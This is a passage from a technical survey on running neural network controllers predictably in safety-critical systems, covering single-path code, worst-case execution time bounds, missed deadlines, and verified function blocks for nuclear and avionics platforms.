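| Controller that optimises online | How many rounds the solver needs | The maximum number of rounds in every cycle |
| Language model | The length of the text | The maximum length every time |

Feed-forward networks are the easiest case. Convolutional networks, common in image processing, apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so they mainly add more loops with fixed iteration counts. Some also take the largest value in each small window, which again needs only max instructions.

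Whether a network keeps this property depends on the software that runs it. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) contrast TensorFlow Lite with their own tool, Keras2C. TensorFlow Lite, which is popular for small devices, uses a general program that can run many different networks and needs an operating system. Keras2C writes a separate C program for each network, with bounded loops and no operating system. The researchers used it for a network with 24,320 connections that steers a model racing car. More recent tools take the same approach. *te-comp* (2026) generates C code in which every loop limit is a constant and the program calls no outside functions. A programmer can still make the sequence of instructions depend on the input, for example by skipping multiplications by zero, which would save time because ReLUs produce many zeros.

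Aircraft engineers are particularly interested in such generators. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) expect aviation software to have its memory and sequence of operations fixed in advance. (They use "single-path" to describe a network whose layers form a simple chain, not a fixed path through the code.) In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend an aeronautical code generator to multi-core processors. They treat dividing the work among cores as a scheduling problem, so each core could still follow its own fixed sequence.

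### Recurrent networks and decision trees

A recurrent network feeds some of its results back into itself, so that earlier inputs influence later outputs. Gauffriau and colleagues leave such networks out, but a recurrent network with a fixed number of steps can still follow a single path, because the program can repeat the same layer that many times. If a controller instead runs one step per control cycle, it has to keep its internal values until the next cycle, which conflicts with the regulators' wish for little retained state.

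Many recurrent networks use smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh in place of ReLU, and standard library routines for these may branch. To stop attackers from learning about a network by timing it, Tyvodar and colleagues replaced tanh with a ratio of two polynomials, which needs a fixed series of additions and multiplications and one division. Outside the range from about −4.97 to 4.97, their program selects −1 or 1. The largest error was below 0.0001. Their version took 88 cycles for every input they tested, compared with about 403 for the standard routine, but they tested only ordinary finite numbers. For a safety controller, engineers would also have to test the network with the approximation in place, because it is no longer exactly the function that they trained.

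A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Hölscher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WCDT*, describe two common ways to program one, as nested if-statements or as a loop that moves from node to node through a table. One of their artificial trees was 18 levels deep and had 4,880 paths. They do not convert trees to single-path code, but under Puschner's rules, converting the nested if-statements would require the program to evaluate all 4,879 comparisons, where the original needs at most 18. Converting the loop adds much less work, because the program always takes 18 steps and, if it reaches a leaf early, stays there for the remaining ones. However, the next position in the table depends on the inputs, and the Common Position restricts computed positions of this kind.

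A program with fewer paths can still have more complex behaviour. The ACAS Xu program has one path but perhaps billions of rules, while the tree above has 4,880 paths and 4,880 rules. A reviewer can follow each of the tree's rules from a short list of comparisons.

### Models that adapt their workload

A network with early exit can stop after a few layers if its confidence is high enough, and runs the remaining layers only for difficult inputs. Under Puschner's loop rule, the program runs all the layers every time and keeps the first output with high enough confidence. The result is correct, but the early exit no longer saves time, so a designer might as well use the full network's output unless the early outputs are better.

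Other networks contain several sub-networks, or experts, and a small router that selects which of them handle each input. If a network has eight experts and normally runs two, running all eight to keep the path fixed quadruples that part of the computation. Choosing among the 45 ACAS Xu networks raises a similar problem. They all have the same shape, so a program could run the same instructions for each and change only the address from which it reads the weights. If the rules forbid changing the address this way, the program has to run all 45 networks and select one result. That takes 585,000 multiplications instead of 13,000, which would eliminate the reduction in computation that Julian and colleagues sought by splitting up the task.

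Some controllers solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. They use a model of the plant, which may be learned, to search for the actions with the best predicted outcome. The search runs in rounds and usually stops when more rounds bring little improvement. If engineers can prove a maximum number of rounds, they can convert the program to a single fixed path without changing its answers. If they choose a limit without such a proof, the program may return an unfinished answer, so it needs a safe command to fall back on. Alternatively, designers can do the optimisation beforehand and train a network to imitate the results, as in the cooling-tower controller at CERN. Each cycle then needs only one inference, but the imitation is approximate.

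Language models show the loop problem most clearly. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stop when they produce an end marker. A single-path version would always generate the maximum number of tokens and discard everything after the marker. *te-comp* also covers a small language model, with 8.3 million parameters, that produces about one token per second on a microcontroller. With a limit of 50 tokens, a single-path version of that model would take about 50 seconds to give even a three-word answer. A controller that has to choose among a few known commands would do better to score them all in one inference.

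### Before and after the network

The code around a branch-free network can reintroduce branches. Scaling the inputs takes a fixed series of operations, and max and min instructions can keep a value within its permitted range. The defensive checks that nuclear regulators require can also become selections. The program computes the network's command in every cycle, sets a flag if a sensor value is implausible, and uses the flag to choose between that command and a safe one. If the network returns NaN, the arithmetic formula passes the NaN on even when the flag selects the safe command, but a conditional move returns the safe command.

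ACAS Xu also needs a loop around its networks. There may be up to 30 intruders, so a single-path program would run the computation for 30 in every cycle, even when few are present. The last step, choosing the best of five scores, needs only four comparisons and selections.

Object detectors are harder to fit to a single path. A network that looks for pedestrians in a camera image often marks the same person with several overlapping boxes. A filter then sorts the boxes by confidence and deletes those that overlap too much with a higher-confidence box. The amount of work varies because the number of boxes changes with every image. A single-path filter needs a fixed number of places, say 100, some of which may be empty. It would compare all 4,950 pairs in every cycle and use flags to mark the deleted boxes. For the sorting, Platzer recommends mergesort over quicksort because it always divides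 a list in half, whatever the values. The limit of 100 places is a safety decision, because in a crowded street the filter would have to ignore the 101st box, and engineers would have to show that this box could not contain the only detection of a pedestrian.

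## A proven bound on execution time

A single path fixes which instructions a program runs, but not how long they take. A controller has to meet its deadline in every control cycle, so engineers want an upper bound on its running time that holds for any input and any state of the hardware. This bound, the worst-case execution time (WCET), applies to one piece of code on one type of processor. Engineers can prove a WCET for a small network on a simple processor. For large vision networks on graphics processors, they have so far had to rely mostly on measurements.

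### Why the same instructions take different times

Memory causes much of the variation. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, much faster memory called a cache. Loading a weight may take one or two processor clock cycles if the weight is in the cache, and a hundred if it is not. An ACAS Xu network has about 53 kilobytes of parameters, which would not fit in a 32-kilobyte cache, a common size. Every run would then have to load some weights from slower memory, and the number could depend on what the processor was doing beforehand.

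Other programs can take up the processor's time. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) timed neural networks on the control computers of DIII-D, an American fusion experiment. One network had to produce a result every millisecond. On an idle processor core, it took about a third of that time and met every deadline. When four other programs were busy on the same core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. With real-time priority, which made the other programs wait, it missed none.

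Clock speed can also change, since many processors slow down to save power or avoid overheating. Another network at DIII-D took 89 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second, but 228 microseconds when it ran 400 times a second. Chen and colleagues observed that the core slows down under light load, so a test at full speed would have underestimated the running time in normal use.

Even a long test may miss the slowest run. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) ran one network on the same input 100,000 times on several computers, so all the variation in execution time came from the hardware and its system software. On the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the longest recorded time kept rising as the test went on. A measured maximum is useful evidence, but a proven bound must also cover runs that nobody has observed.

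### How static analysis finds a bound

A timing analysis tool starts by dividing the compiled program into blocks. Each block is a stretch of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end. The tool needs two numbers for each block i: the most clock cycles that one execution can take, c_i, and the number of times the block runs, x_i. The bound is then

WCET = maximum of (c_1·x_1 + c_2·x_2 + … + c_n·x_n)

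The maximum is over all the counts that the program's flow permits. For example, a loop cannot run more times than its limit, and the program must leave each block as many times as it enters it.

Suppose a program applies ReLU to 50 sums in a loop. One block loads a sum and checks its sign, which takes at most 4 clock cycles. A second block replaces a negative sum with zero, which takes at most 2. The first block runs 50 times and the second runs between 0 and 50 times, so the bound is 50 × 4 + 50 × 2 = 300 clock cycles. The program can take that long only if all 50 sums are negative. The trained network may never produce that pattern, but a tool that examines only the program's control flow cannot rule it out.

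If the program uses a max instruction instead, it has one block, which might take at most 5 clock cycles and always runs 50 times, so the bound is 250 cycles. In a single-path program every count is a constant like this, so there is nothing to maximise. Only the time c_i that each block takes on the hardware remains uncertain, and the tool has to treat a memory access as slow unless it can prove otherwise.

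Adding up the worst-case time of each block also assumes that a step that finishes early never makes the whole program take longer. On some processors it can, for instance because later instructions then need the same part of the chip at the same time. This effect is called a timing anomaly, and it can make the sum too low. *MultiVic*, the processor for predictable inference mentioned earlier, uses a core design without timing anomalies so that engineers can analyse each part separately and combine the results.

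### A bound for an ACAS Xu network

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply a value by a weight and add the product to a running total. An ACAS Xu network needs 13,000 of these steps, one for each weight. If each step takes at most 10 clock cycles, they take at most 130,000 cycles in total, which gives a bound of 1.3 milliseconds on a 100 MHz processor. At 10 cycles each, the 300 ReLUs and 305 biases add only about 0.06 milliseconds.

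The system has one second to produce its advice, which is enough for more than 700 inferences. With the maximum of 30 intruders, it could evaluate about 24 possible states for each. The deadline therefore looks achievable on a modest processor if the assumption of 10 clock cycles holds.

A network that interprets camera images may need a billion multiply-accumulate steps. At the same rate, one inference would take 100 seconds. A processor a hundred times faster would still need one second per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. Designers therefore use accelerators, chips that perform hundreds or thousands of these steps at once, but most accelerators are harder to analyse than a simple processor.

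### Generating code that a tool can analyse

Pearce and colleagues say that static timing analysis has two requirements. A tool must be able to turn the compiled program into a map of its blocks and their connections, and the processor must have predictable timing. The C programs that Keras2C generates meet the first requirement, which popular machine-learning software often does not meet.

For the second condition they used Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. One of its caches holds whole functions and another holds only stack data, which makes it easier to predict what each will contain. Their racing-car network had to issue a command every 100 milliseconds, during which the car travelled up to 24 centimetres. With Patmos running at 50 MHz, the analysis tool gave these bounds:

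| Network | Size | Fixed-point bound | Floating-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 24,320 connections | 83 ms | 3,235 ms |
| LeNet-5, a small image network | 60,000 parameters | 752 ms | 30,381 ms |

The car's controller meets its deadline with 17 milliseconds to spare when it uses fixed-point arithmetic. The floating-point bound is 39 times longer, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting how long floating-point calculations take. The actual running time might be much shorter, but they could not prove it. Besides making addition exact, fixed-point arithmetic therefore makes execution time easier to bound on a processor like this.

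Execution time depends heavily on how long each step takes. The fixed-point bound amounts to about 170 clock cycles per connection. At that rate, an ACAS Xu network on a 100 MHz processor would need 22 milliseconds instead of 1.3, and the system could complete only 45 inferences per second, too few for 30 intruders with several possible states each.

Pearce and colleagues also compared their generated code with TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi, running each network a million times. For the racing car, TensorFlow Lite was about ten times as fast on average, at 0.096 milliseconds against 0.98. But its slowest run took 2.27 milliseconds, while the slowest run of the generated code took 1.40. Making execution time more predictable can therefore reduce average speed, though neither maximum is a proven bound.

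*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar generator for aviation, which handles feedforward networks trained in advance. It produces C code that is meant to preserve the trained model's behaviour, be traceable, and suit OTAWA, an open timing analysis tool. Preserving the behaviour matters because a bound is of little use if the program computes something slightly different from the network that engineers tested.

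### Dividing a network among several cores

The original ACETONE used a single core, which limits the size of network that can meet a given deadline. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended it to multi-core processors because they think the aeronautical sector is not yet ready to put dedicated accelerators on board.

Their method treats the network as a graph in which each layer is a task with its own WCET. If one layer uses another's output, the connection between them is labelled with the time needed to transfer that output between cores. A scheduler then assigns each layer a core and a start time so that the whole network finishes as early as possible. Each core finishes the layer it is running before starting other work. The scheduler may also assign the same layer to several cores when repeating the calculation is quicker than sending the result.

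Finding the best schedule is a hard mathematical problem. For random graphs with 50 tasks, an exact solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often reached its one-hour limit, while an approximate method took less than two minutes. Engineers compute the schedule before the program runs, so a slow search does not delay the controller.

The main test used a network based on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that has some sections with four parallel branches. On four cores, the bound for the parallel part fell by 46%, from 4.81 billion to 2.60 billion clock cycles. The bound for the whole network fell by only 8%, from 29.0 billion to 26.8 billion. This is because two early convolutions account for about 83% of the work, and the method did not divide them among the cores, so each core computed them separately. The researchers suggest that designers split such layers beforehand to create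 more parallel branches.

The generated program is not strictly single-path, because a core that needs data from another waits in a loop until a flag in shared memory changes, and the number of iterations depends on how quickly the other core finishes. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues can still bound the execution time by adding up the worst-case times on each core up to the exchange and taking the largest total.

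The cores also slow one another down because they share memory. The researchers did not analyse this interference in detail but allowed for a margin on each WCET. When they ran the code on a real four-core processor, copying the input took 3.4 times as long when all the cores did it as when one did. Most other layers changed little. The whole network was 8% faster on four cores, as predicted, but the parallel part improved by only 31%.

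OTAWA could not model that processor, so the researchers calculated their bounds for a different ARM chip. The results support the scheduling method but do not prove a bound for the hardware that ran the code. The bounds are also long. At a billion clock cycles per second, the bound of 26.8 billion cycles would be about 27 seconds for a single image.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, performs many multiply-accumulate steps in parallel, and its own hardware schedules much of the work. Gauffriau and colleagues tested whether code with a fixed sequence would run in a steady time on a GPU. They split a small network into three parts, each controlled by a separate processor core, and ran it on a Jetson Xavier, an embedded computer from NVIDIA. Their code had no if-statements and no loops with varying limits.

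Over ten runs, the whole network took between 16.3 and 54.0 milliseconds, with an average of 24.3. The first convolution alone varied much less, from 0.323 to 0.327 milliseconds. This suggests that the variation came more from what happened between calculations, such as starting work on the GPU, sharing it among the three parts, and waiting for results, than from the arithmetic. The researchers did not establish the cause. Ten runs are too few to indicate the worst case, but they show that removing branches does not make the running time constant. Gauffriau and colleagues describe NVIDIA's GPUs as black boxes for which they cannot guarantee a worst-case execution time (WCET).

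Chen and colleagues found a similar explanation for small networks in the DIII-D measurements. Copying data, starting calculations and synchronising took up most of the time on a GPU. For the smallest network, 99% of responses came within 3.6 microseconds on one ordinary processor core and within 28 microseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. The single core was faster for seven of the nine networks that could run on both. A small learned controller may therefore run no faster on an accelerator, and using one may rule out a proven bound on execution time.

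Sharing a GPU can be worse. When Chen and colleagues ran all eleven of their networks on the A100 as separate tasks with priorities, the tasks missed more than 39,000 deadlines over three runs. Merging networks into combined programs reduced competition on the GPU and eliminated the misses, but the smallest network then had to wait for the others and took up to 823 microseconds in 99% of cycles.

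Much research on GPU timing tries to improve predictions rather than prove bounds. *DARIS* (2025) describes a scheduler for soft real-time systems, where an occasional late result is acceptable. The scheduler uses the longest recent run of each part of a network to estimate how long that part will take, since fixed worst-case estimates tend to be too conservative when several networks share a GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) keeps the processing loop on the GPU and evaluates this approach by the gap between the longest and shortest measured response times. Both approaches may make delays rarer, but they do not rule them out.

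### Hardware with predictable timing

Some designers avoid these problems by changing the hardware. *MultiVic* replaces caches with scratchpads, which are small, fast memories that a program has to fill explicitly. Each core has its own scratchpads, and a separate management core moves data in and out on a timetable fixed before the program runs. The cores therefore cannot delay one another by competing for memory. The only remaining source of variation is the time it takes to access external memory, so the timetable has to allow for the slowest possible access.

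This design requires a data flow that does not depend on the input. Ordinary feedforward networks satisfy this condition, but a program that skips multiplications by zero may not. In 100 runs of a large matrix multiplication, the running time varied very little. The developers programmed this test by hand and have not yet built the compiler that would deploy entire networks.

Programmable logic goes further, because engineers configure the circuits themselves instead of writing instructions for a processor. If a circuit always takes C clock cycles at frequency f, its running time is C/f. Que and colleagues used programmable logic to turn images from six car cameras into a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Because the cameras are fixed to the car, they could calculate in advance which image positions contribute to each part of the map. One of their circuits always takes 688,023 clock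 cycles at 200 MHz, or 3.44 milliseconds, whatever the images contain.

They could prove such a bound for only 11.6 milliseconds of work per image set, while the complete system takes about 1.3 seconds. They had to rely on measurements for the rest. Memory was again part of the difficulty. A second circuit takes about 4.7 milliseconds to calculate, but 52.5 milliseconds when it also fetches large tables from external memory. This rose to as much as 88.7 milliseconds when other processor cores used that memory heavily.

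Even so, the board was steadier than the GPUs. With a standard image network, its longest running time over 100,000 runs was at most 1.5 times the median, compared with 4.4 times on the Jetson Orin and 23.6 times on one data-centre GPU. But the right software settings differed from those at DIII-D. Real-time priority made the delays on this board worse, while reserving processor cores for the task nearly eliminated them. A remedy that worked on one computer may therefore not work on another.

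Que and colleagues also added a watchdog. If a new map is late, the watchdog publishes the previous one, adjusted for the car's movement and marked as out of date. In a test with 300,000 frames and a 100-millisecond deadline, every frame produced an output no more than 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline. The test used a smaller workload than the full system, which is too slow for that deadline. The old map also cannot show a pedestrian who has just appeared, so the car may lack information it needs even when the output is on time.

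### Can a controller miss a deadline safely?

In a hard real-time system, even one missed deadline counts as a failure. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) argue that this standard is becoming impractical. Modern processors have caches and other features that occasionally cause very long running times. A safe WCET must cover these rare cases, so designers reserve a lot of processor time that the controller rarely uses. A late command may also do little harm during steady driving but much more during a sharp manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues therefore propose calculating how far missed deadlines can push the controlled system off course.

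A weakly-hard constraint limits the pattern of missed deadlines. It might require the controller to meet at least nine of any ten consecutive deadlines, or never to miss more than one in a row. Designers also have to decide what happens after a miss. The system can repeat the last command or send zero, and it can abandon the late calculation or let it finish and skip the next one.

The measure of harm is the largest distance between the system's actual state x[k] and the state x_nom[k] it would have had without any misses:

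deviation = maximum over k of the distance between x[k] and x_nom[k]

Each deadline is either met or missed, so without any constraint there are 2^100 possible patterns over 100 control cycles. Xu and colleagues avoid checking them all by calculating a set of states that is certain to contain every possible outcome. This gives an upper bound on the deviation, which may be larger than the true maximum.

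One of their examples is a model racing car with a control cycle of 20 milliseconds and a safety limit of 0.01 on the deviation. When the controller misses a deadline, the system abandons the calculation and sends a command of zero. If the controller never misses two deadlines in a row, the deviation is at most 0.0070, which is within the limit. If it can miss two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169 and the researchers can no longer guarantee safety. The car is stable in both cases, meaning it eventually returns to its course, so a stability test alone would not reveal the problem.

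The response to a miss also matters. In a separate comparison, the car always deviated least when the system repeated the last command, so the second case might pass with that policy. The example uses a simplified linear model of the car and a conventional controller. A ReLU network would be harder to analyse this way because the formula it applies changes with the activation pattern.

One argument for hard deadlines is that, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, assuming every deadline is met lets control engineers design the controller separately from the programmers who implement it. Avionics certification depends on a similar separation. *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that time partitioning lets engineers verify each component's timing on its own. In its example, a program must issue a cockpit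 warning within 100 milliseconds of detecting a stall. To guarantee this, engineers need to know the program's WCET. If the program may miss deadlines, they also need a model of how the aircraft responds, and may have to repeat that analysis whenever the software's timing changes.

A more basic difficulty is that a weakly-hard constraint itself needs proof. A low average miss rate is not enough, because the causes of delay can persist for many control cycles. In the DIII-D test with four competing programs, the network met only 65 of 20,000 deadlines, so it must have missed at least 300 in a row at some point. An analysis that allows only one miss in a row would not have applied. To rule out such a run, engineers need to bound the interference from other programs, which is also much of the work in proving a WCET.

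For a protection system, the two positions may be closer than they seem. Suppose a reactor must begin to shut down within 500 milliseconds of a fault and the program runs every 100 milliseconds. The designers might tolerate one missed cycle if the shutdown signal still arrives in time. But the 500-millisecond limit is itself a hard deadline, and they still have to prove that the total delay cannot exceed it.

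Tolerating missed deadlines therefore makes the most sense for large vision networks, where a proven WCET is unavailable or too long to be useful. Small networks like those in ACAS Xu need this tolerance less, because engineers can run them on a simple processor with a proven WCET and keep the hard deadline.

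## Verified reusable function blocks

Engineers usually program industrial controllers by drawing a diagram of function blocks rather than writing in a general-purpose language. Lines in the diagram carry values from one block to the next, and a tool turns the diagram into a program. The standard steps of a neural network can also be blocks. If engineers define these blocks exactly and verify them, they can show that a program computes a given network correctly. They still have to show that the network does what the plant needs, and verified blocks help very little with that.

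### Diagrams in place of code

IEC 61131-3, the main standard for programming industrial controllers, covers several languages, including a graphical one called function block diagram. A function block can keep values from one control cycle to the next. A timer, for example, has to remember when its input switched on. An engineer can place several timers in one diagram, each with its own memory and settings, such as a five-second delay.

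IEC 61499 is a newer standard for systems that may span several controllers. *Faster Function Blocks for Precision Timed Industrial Automation* (Pearce, Roop and colleagues) uses the example of a sawmill whose blades must stop when they touch skin, with a control program made of 28 blocks. A basic block contains a chart of states and the calculations for each state. A composite block contains a network of other blocks, and a service interface block reads or writes the hardware. Blocks exchange events and data, and a data input changes only when its event arrives.

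Such a diagram shows the connections between blocks but not necessarily the order in which they run. According to Pearce and colleagues, one tool runs the blocks in the order they receive events, while another visits them in turn by priority. The same diagram could therefore behave differently on two controllers even if every block is correct. With event-driven execution, if events can circulate in a loop, the controller either loses some events or needs a queue with no fixed limit, which conflicts with the ban on dynamic storage.

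Pearce and colleagues instead use a synchronous interpretation, in which the controller runs every block once in each control cycle. A value that one block sends reaches the next block only in the following cycle, so the order of the blocks within a cycle makes no difference, but each handoff adds a cycle of delay. If a designer made each of the seven computing layers in an ACAS Xu network a separate block, the answer would arrive six cycles later than if one block computed the whole network.

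The translation into code also affects how well engineers can analyse the program. An earlier compiler placed each block's calculations in a loop, and most timing tools then included an impossible case in which the longest calculation ran twice in a row. Pearce and colleagues wrote a compiler that avoids this loop. Together with a multi-core processor and better use of memory, it shortened worst-case execution times by 60%.

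### Why safety rules favour restricted languages

In a pure block language, engineers can choose blocks, connect them and set their parameters, but they cannot write a recursive subroutine, request memory or use a pointer. IEC 61508 calls this a limited variability language. Most of the coding rules described earlier therefore apply only to the few people who write the blocks and the code generator. Perhaps more importantly, a process engineer who knows how the cooling system should behave can check the diagram without being a programmer.

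The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software strongly recommends that programmers write application software in a language suited to the problem rather than one close to the machine. It also expects them to build range checks into library blocks, so that a block detects an invalid input and produces a safe output.

The task force recommends using a tool to check whether a diagram follows the rules for connecting blocks. It also asks for tests, inspections or static analysis to find connections that follow the rules but are wrong. For example, if an engineer connects a pressure signal to the block that compares the temperature with its limit, the tool may accept the diagram because both signals are numbers.

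### TELEPERM XS

TELEPERM XS is a platform for reactor protection and other nuclear safety systems, made by the French company Framatome. Framatome's product brochure, *TELEPERM XS*, dates the first installation to 1998 and reports more than 250 digital safety systems in nuclear plants. The brochure is a vendor's account, but it clearly describes how a diagram becomes a running program.

Suppose a reactor must shut down when at least two of four sensors measure a temperature above a set limit. The engineer selects four threshold blocks and a voting block from the library, connects them, and enters the limit. The design tool stores this function diagram in a project database, together with a description of the hardware. For each processing module, a code generator writes source code from the diagrams. A compiler and a linker turn this code into an executable program and join it to the standard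 operating software, which includes a library of more than 400 blocks.

Engineers test the functions first in simulation and later on the assembled equipment, with simulated plant signals. In operation, the program processes the diagrams in a fixed cycle, typically every 50 milliseconds. Framatome says assessors can analyse an application without knowing how the blocks work internally.

This division of labour also determines the licensing process. The IEC standard on platform qualification (IEC, 2026) separates the assessment of the platform's suitability from the assessment of the plant's own program and its safety functions. The table shows how this division applies to TELEPERM XS and what would correspond to it in a neural network.

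| | Qualified once, for the platform | Assessed for each plant |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Block library, operating software, engineering tools | Function diagrams |
| Values | Limits on how engineers may configure the platform | Trip limits, delays, controller gains |
| Evidence | Reviews and tests of the blocks, type tests of the hardware | Simulation and tests of the integrated system |
| Neural network | Operators, such as a weighted sum or ReLU | Arrangement of the layers, weights and biases |

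Platform qualification includes building a representative system, but that system cannot cover every configuration customers might want. The task force warns that approval independent of the plant demonstrates only properties of the components. A program that is correct for one set of data may be wrong for another, so the task force considers it essential to test the plant's own software in its own environment.

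Engineers could build the valve controller from five simple blocks, one for each of its arithmetic steps. Larger networks built this way would not fit on a processing module. Framatome gives a limit of 8,190 blocks per module, and an ACAS Xu network would need 13,000 multipliers. If one block computed the weighted sums of a whole layer and another applied the ReLUs, the same network would need only 13 blocks. Machine-learning software already has blocks of this size, called operators.

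### What an operator's definition has to settle

A verified block needs a more precise specification than a layer's formula, such as Wx + b, because two programs can follow the same description and compute different results. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of the input. If the windows do not fit the input exactly, the program adds padding, extra positions that are never chosen as the largest value. The training program Keras adds padding at the end, while PyTorch adds equal amounts at both ends.

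For the row 3, 7, 2, 4, 9 and windows of two values, Keras forms the windows (3, 7), (2, 4) and (9), and returns their maximums, 7, 4 and 9. With a padding of one, PyTorch forms (3), (7, 2) and (4, 9), and returns 3, 7 and 9. Both results have three values, so checking the sizes would not reveal the difference. To convert one version into the other, engineers have to insert the padding as a separate step.

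Gauffriau and colleagues therefore wanted a format that leaves no room for interpretation, and chose NNEF, the Neural Network Exchange Format. It describes a network in a readable text file, with one line for each step. A convolution's line lists all its settings, including the padding on each side, and a ReLU has its own line instead of being included in the convolution's. Each line stores its result under a new name, which makes it easier to trace the generated code back to the description. The weights are in separate files.

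NNEF did not formally define when each step may run, so the researchers added a rule that a step can run as soon as its inputs are available. Because a feedforward network has no loops and no step overwrites another's result, any order that follows the rule is valid. This avoids the ambiguity that different tools introduced into IEC 61499.

The arithmetic also needs to be defined. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a trained model. Each level adds detail to the one before it. The table gives an example of each for a single layer.

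| Level | What the description adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formula | h = max(0, Wx + b) |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | 8-bit integers, where 127 + 1 gives 127 |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and any approximations | Add the products from left to right |
| SL3 | The use of registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Multiply and add in one step, and round once |

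The last level, SL3, is necessary because some processors can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds only the final result, while separate operations round twice. A processor may also hold intermediate results with extra digits, which are lost if the compiler moves a value to ordinary memory. The outputs on the aircraft's computer match those of the training program bit for bit only at SL3. This level takes the most work to reach and ties the description to a particular processor and compiler.

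### Why the order of additions matters

In the 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 or 1 depending on the order of the steps. Few networks contain numbers this far apart, but the order can also slightly change the result of ordinary sums.

The gap between 1 and the next larger number the program can represent is 2^−23, or about 0.00000012. Suppose that a unit adds 1, two products of 2^−24 each (half that gap), and then a bias of −1. If a program starts with 1, adding each product rounds back to 1, and the bias brings the result to zero. If another program adds the two products first, they make up the full gap, so adding 1 gives about 1.00000012 and the bias leaves a small positive number. The ReLU is therefore off in the first program and on in the second.

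Differences of this size occur in practice. Gauffriau and colleagues ran 100 random inputs through two versions of a network, one in PyTorch and one in their own code for a graphics processor. The outputs differed by about 10^−7 on average. The researchers could not eliminate the difference because they could not find out exactly which convolution algorithm PyTorch used.

ReLU has no jump at zero, so switching a unit on or off there hardly changes the network's output. But ACAS Xu then gives the advisory with the best score, so if "strong left" and "strong right" are almost tied, a difference of 10^−7 can reverse the turn. Even if either advisory would be acceptable by itself, engineers could no longer predict what the aircraft does from a test on the training computer, and two redundant computers with different processors might disagree.

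Exact reproduction is not always necessary. Valot and colleagues require instead that the final program still pass the checks that the trained model passed, and they calculate how much deviation this allows. Suppose that the output may differ from the correct value by at most R at any test point, and that the trained model's largest error is E. The deployed program is then acceptable if it differs from the trained model by no more than

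ε = R − E

If the limit is 0.05 and the trained model is off by up to 0.04, the implementation may add up to 0.01. If the model is already off by up to 0.05, the program must reproduce its outputs exactly. Valot and colleagues report that reduced-precision versions and versions on embedded hardware can still meet the original criteria. The calculation covers only the test data, so neither the trained model's error nor the added deviation has a proven limit between test points.

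### Fixed-point error and overflow

Fixed-point numbers remove the problem of order but introduce errors of their own. A program that rounds each value to the nearest unit stores it with an error of at most half a unit. If a weight w has an error of up to e_w and an input x has an error of up to e_x, the error of their product is at most

|w|·e_x + |x|·e_w + e_w·e_x

Suppose that all weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/256. Each stored value can be off by 1/512, and each product by about 0.004. The error in a sum of 50 products could then reach about 0.2, which is too much for most controllers. Rounding to multiples of 1/65,536 instead reduces this to about 0.0008.

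Later layers can enlarge the error again. A unit multiplies the errors it receives by its weights, so the worst-case error grows by a factor equal to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If this sum is 5 in each of five further layers, the factor is 5^5 = 3,125, and the bound of 0.0008 grows to more than 2. Actual errors mostly cancel and are usually far smaller. But an engineer who must justify the accuracy, as the nuclear regulators require, cannot do so from the blocks alone, because the result depends on the weights.

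Overflow can cause much larger errors. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. Suppose the valve controller uses such integers with a unit of 1/64, and the plant is as hot as the sensor can report, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both hidden units return 1.0, stored as 64, and the final adder has to compute 64 + 64 = 128. Many processors wrap around to −128, a command of −2.0, which leaves the cooling valve shut. An adder that stops at the largest representable number returns 127, which opens the valve fully. Either adder could pass every test against its own specification, so the specification has to state what happens on overflow.

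### A safety profile for ONNX

The network exchange format ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) has many more users than NNEF, but its operator definitions keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters*, a 2023 study of ONNX and similar tools, counted 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An operator's name therefore identifies a fixed block only if the version is also stated.

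*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) described an effort to create an ONNX profile for safety-related systems as "still embryonic". The effort, called SONNX or Safe ONNX, includes companies and research organisations such as Airbus, Thales and ONERA. In *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference, Jenn presented the limitations of ONNX for certification and the group's first results. Two 2026 conferences have accepted papers from the group, one on operators and one on the graphs that connect them, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a participating company.

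The software accompanying *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows what a verified block might look like. Each operator has a document with a description in words, a mathematical definition and examples. The researchers then write the definition in Why3, a language for machine-checked proofs, along with a second version that works step by step on data stored as it would be in a C program. They prove that the second version implements the first, then use a tool to extract C code from the second.

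So far the collection covers only some operators, and its example network is a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped function. The proofs apply to the source code, so engineers still have to check the compiler's output and the details that Valot and colleagues place at SL3. Critical Software suggests using the verified code as a reference. Engineers could run a faster implementation on the same inputs and investigate any difference in the results.

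### Is a network of verified blocks itself verified?

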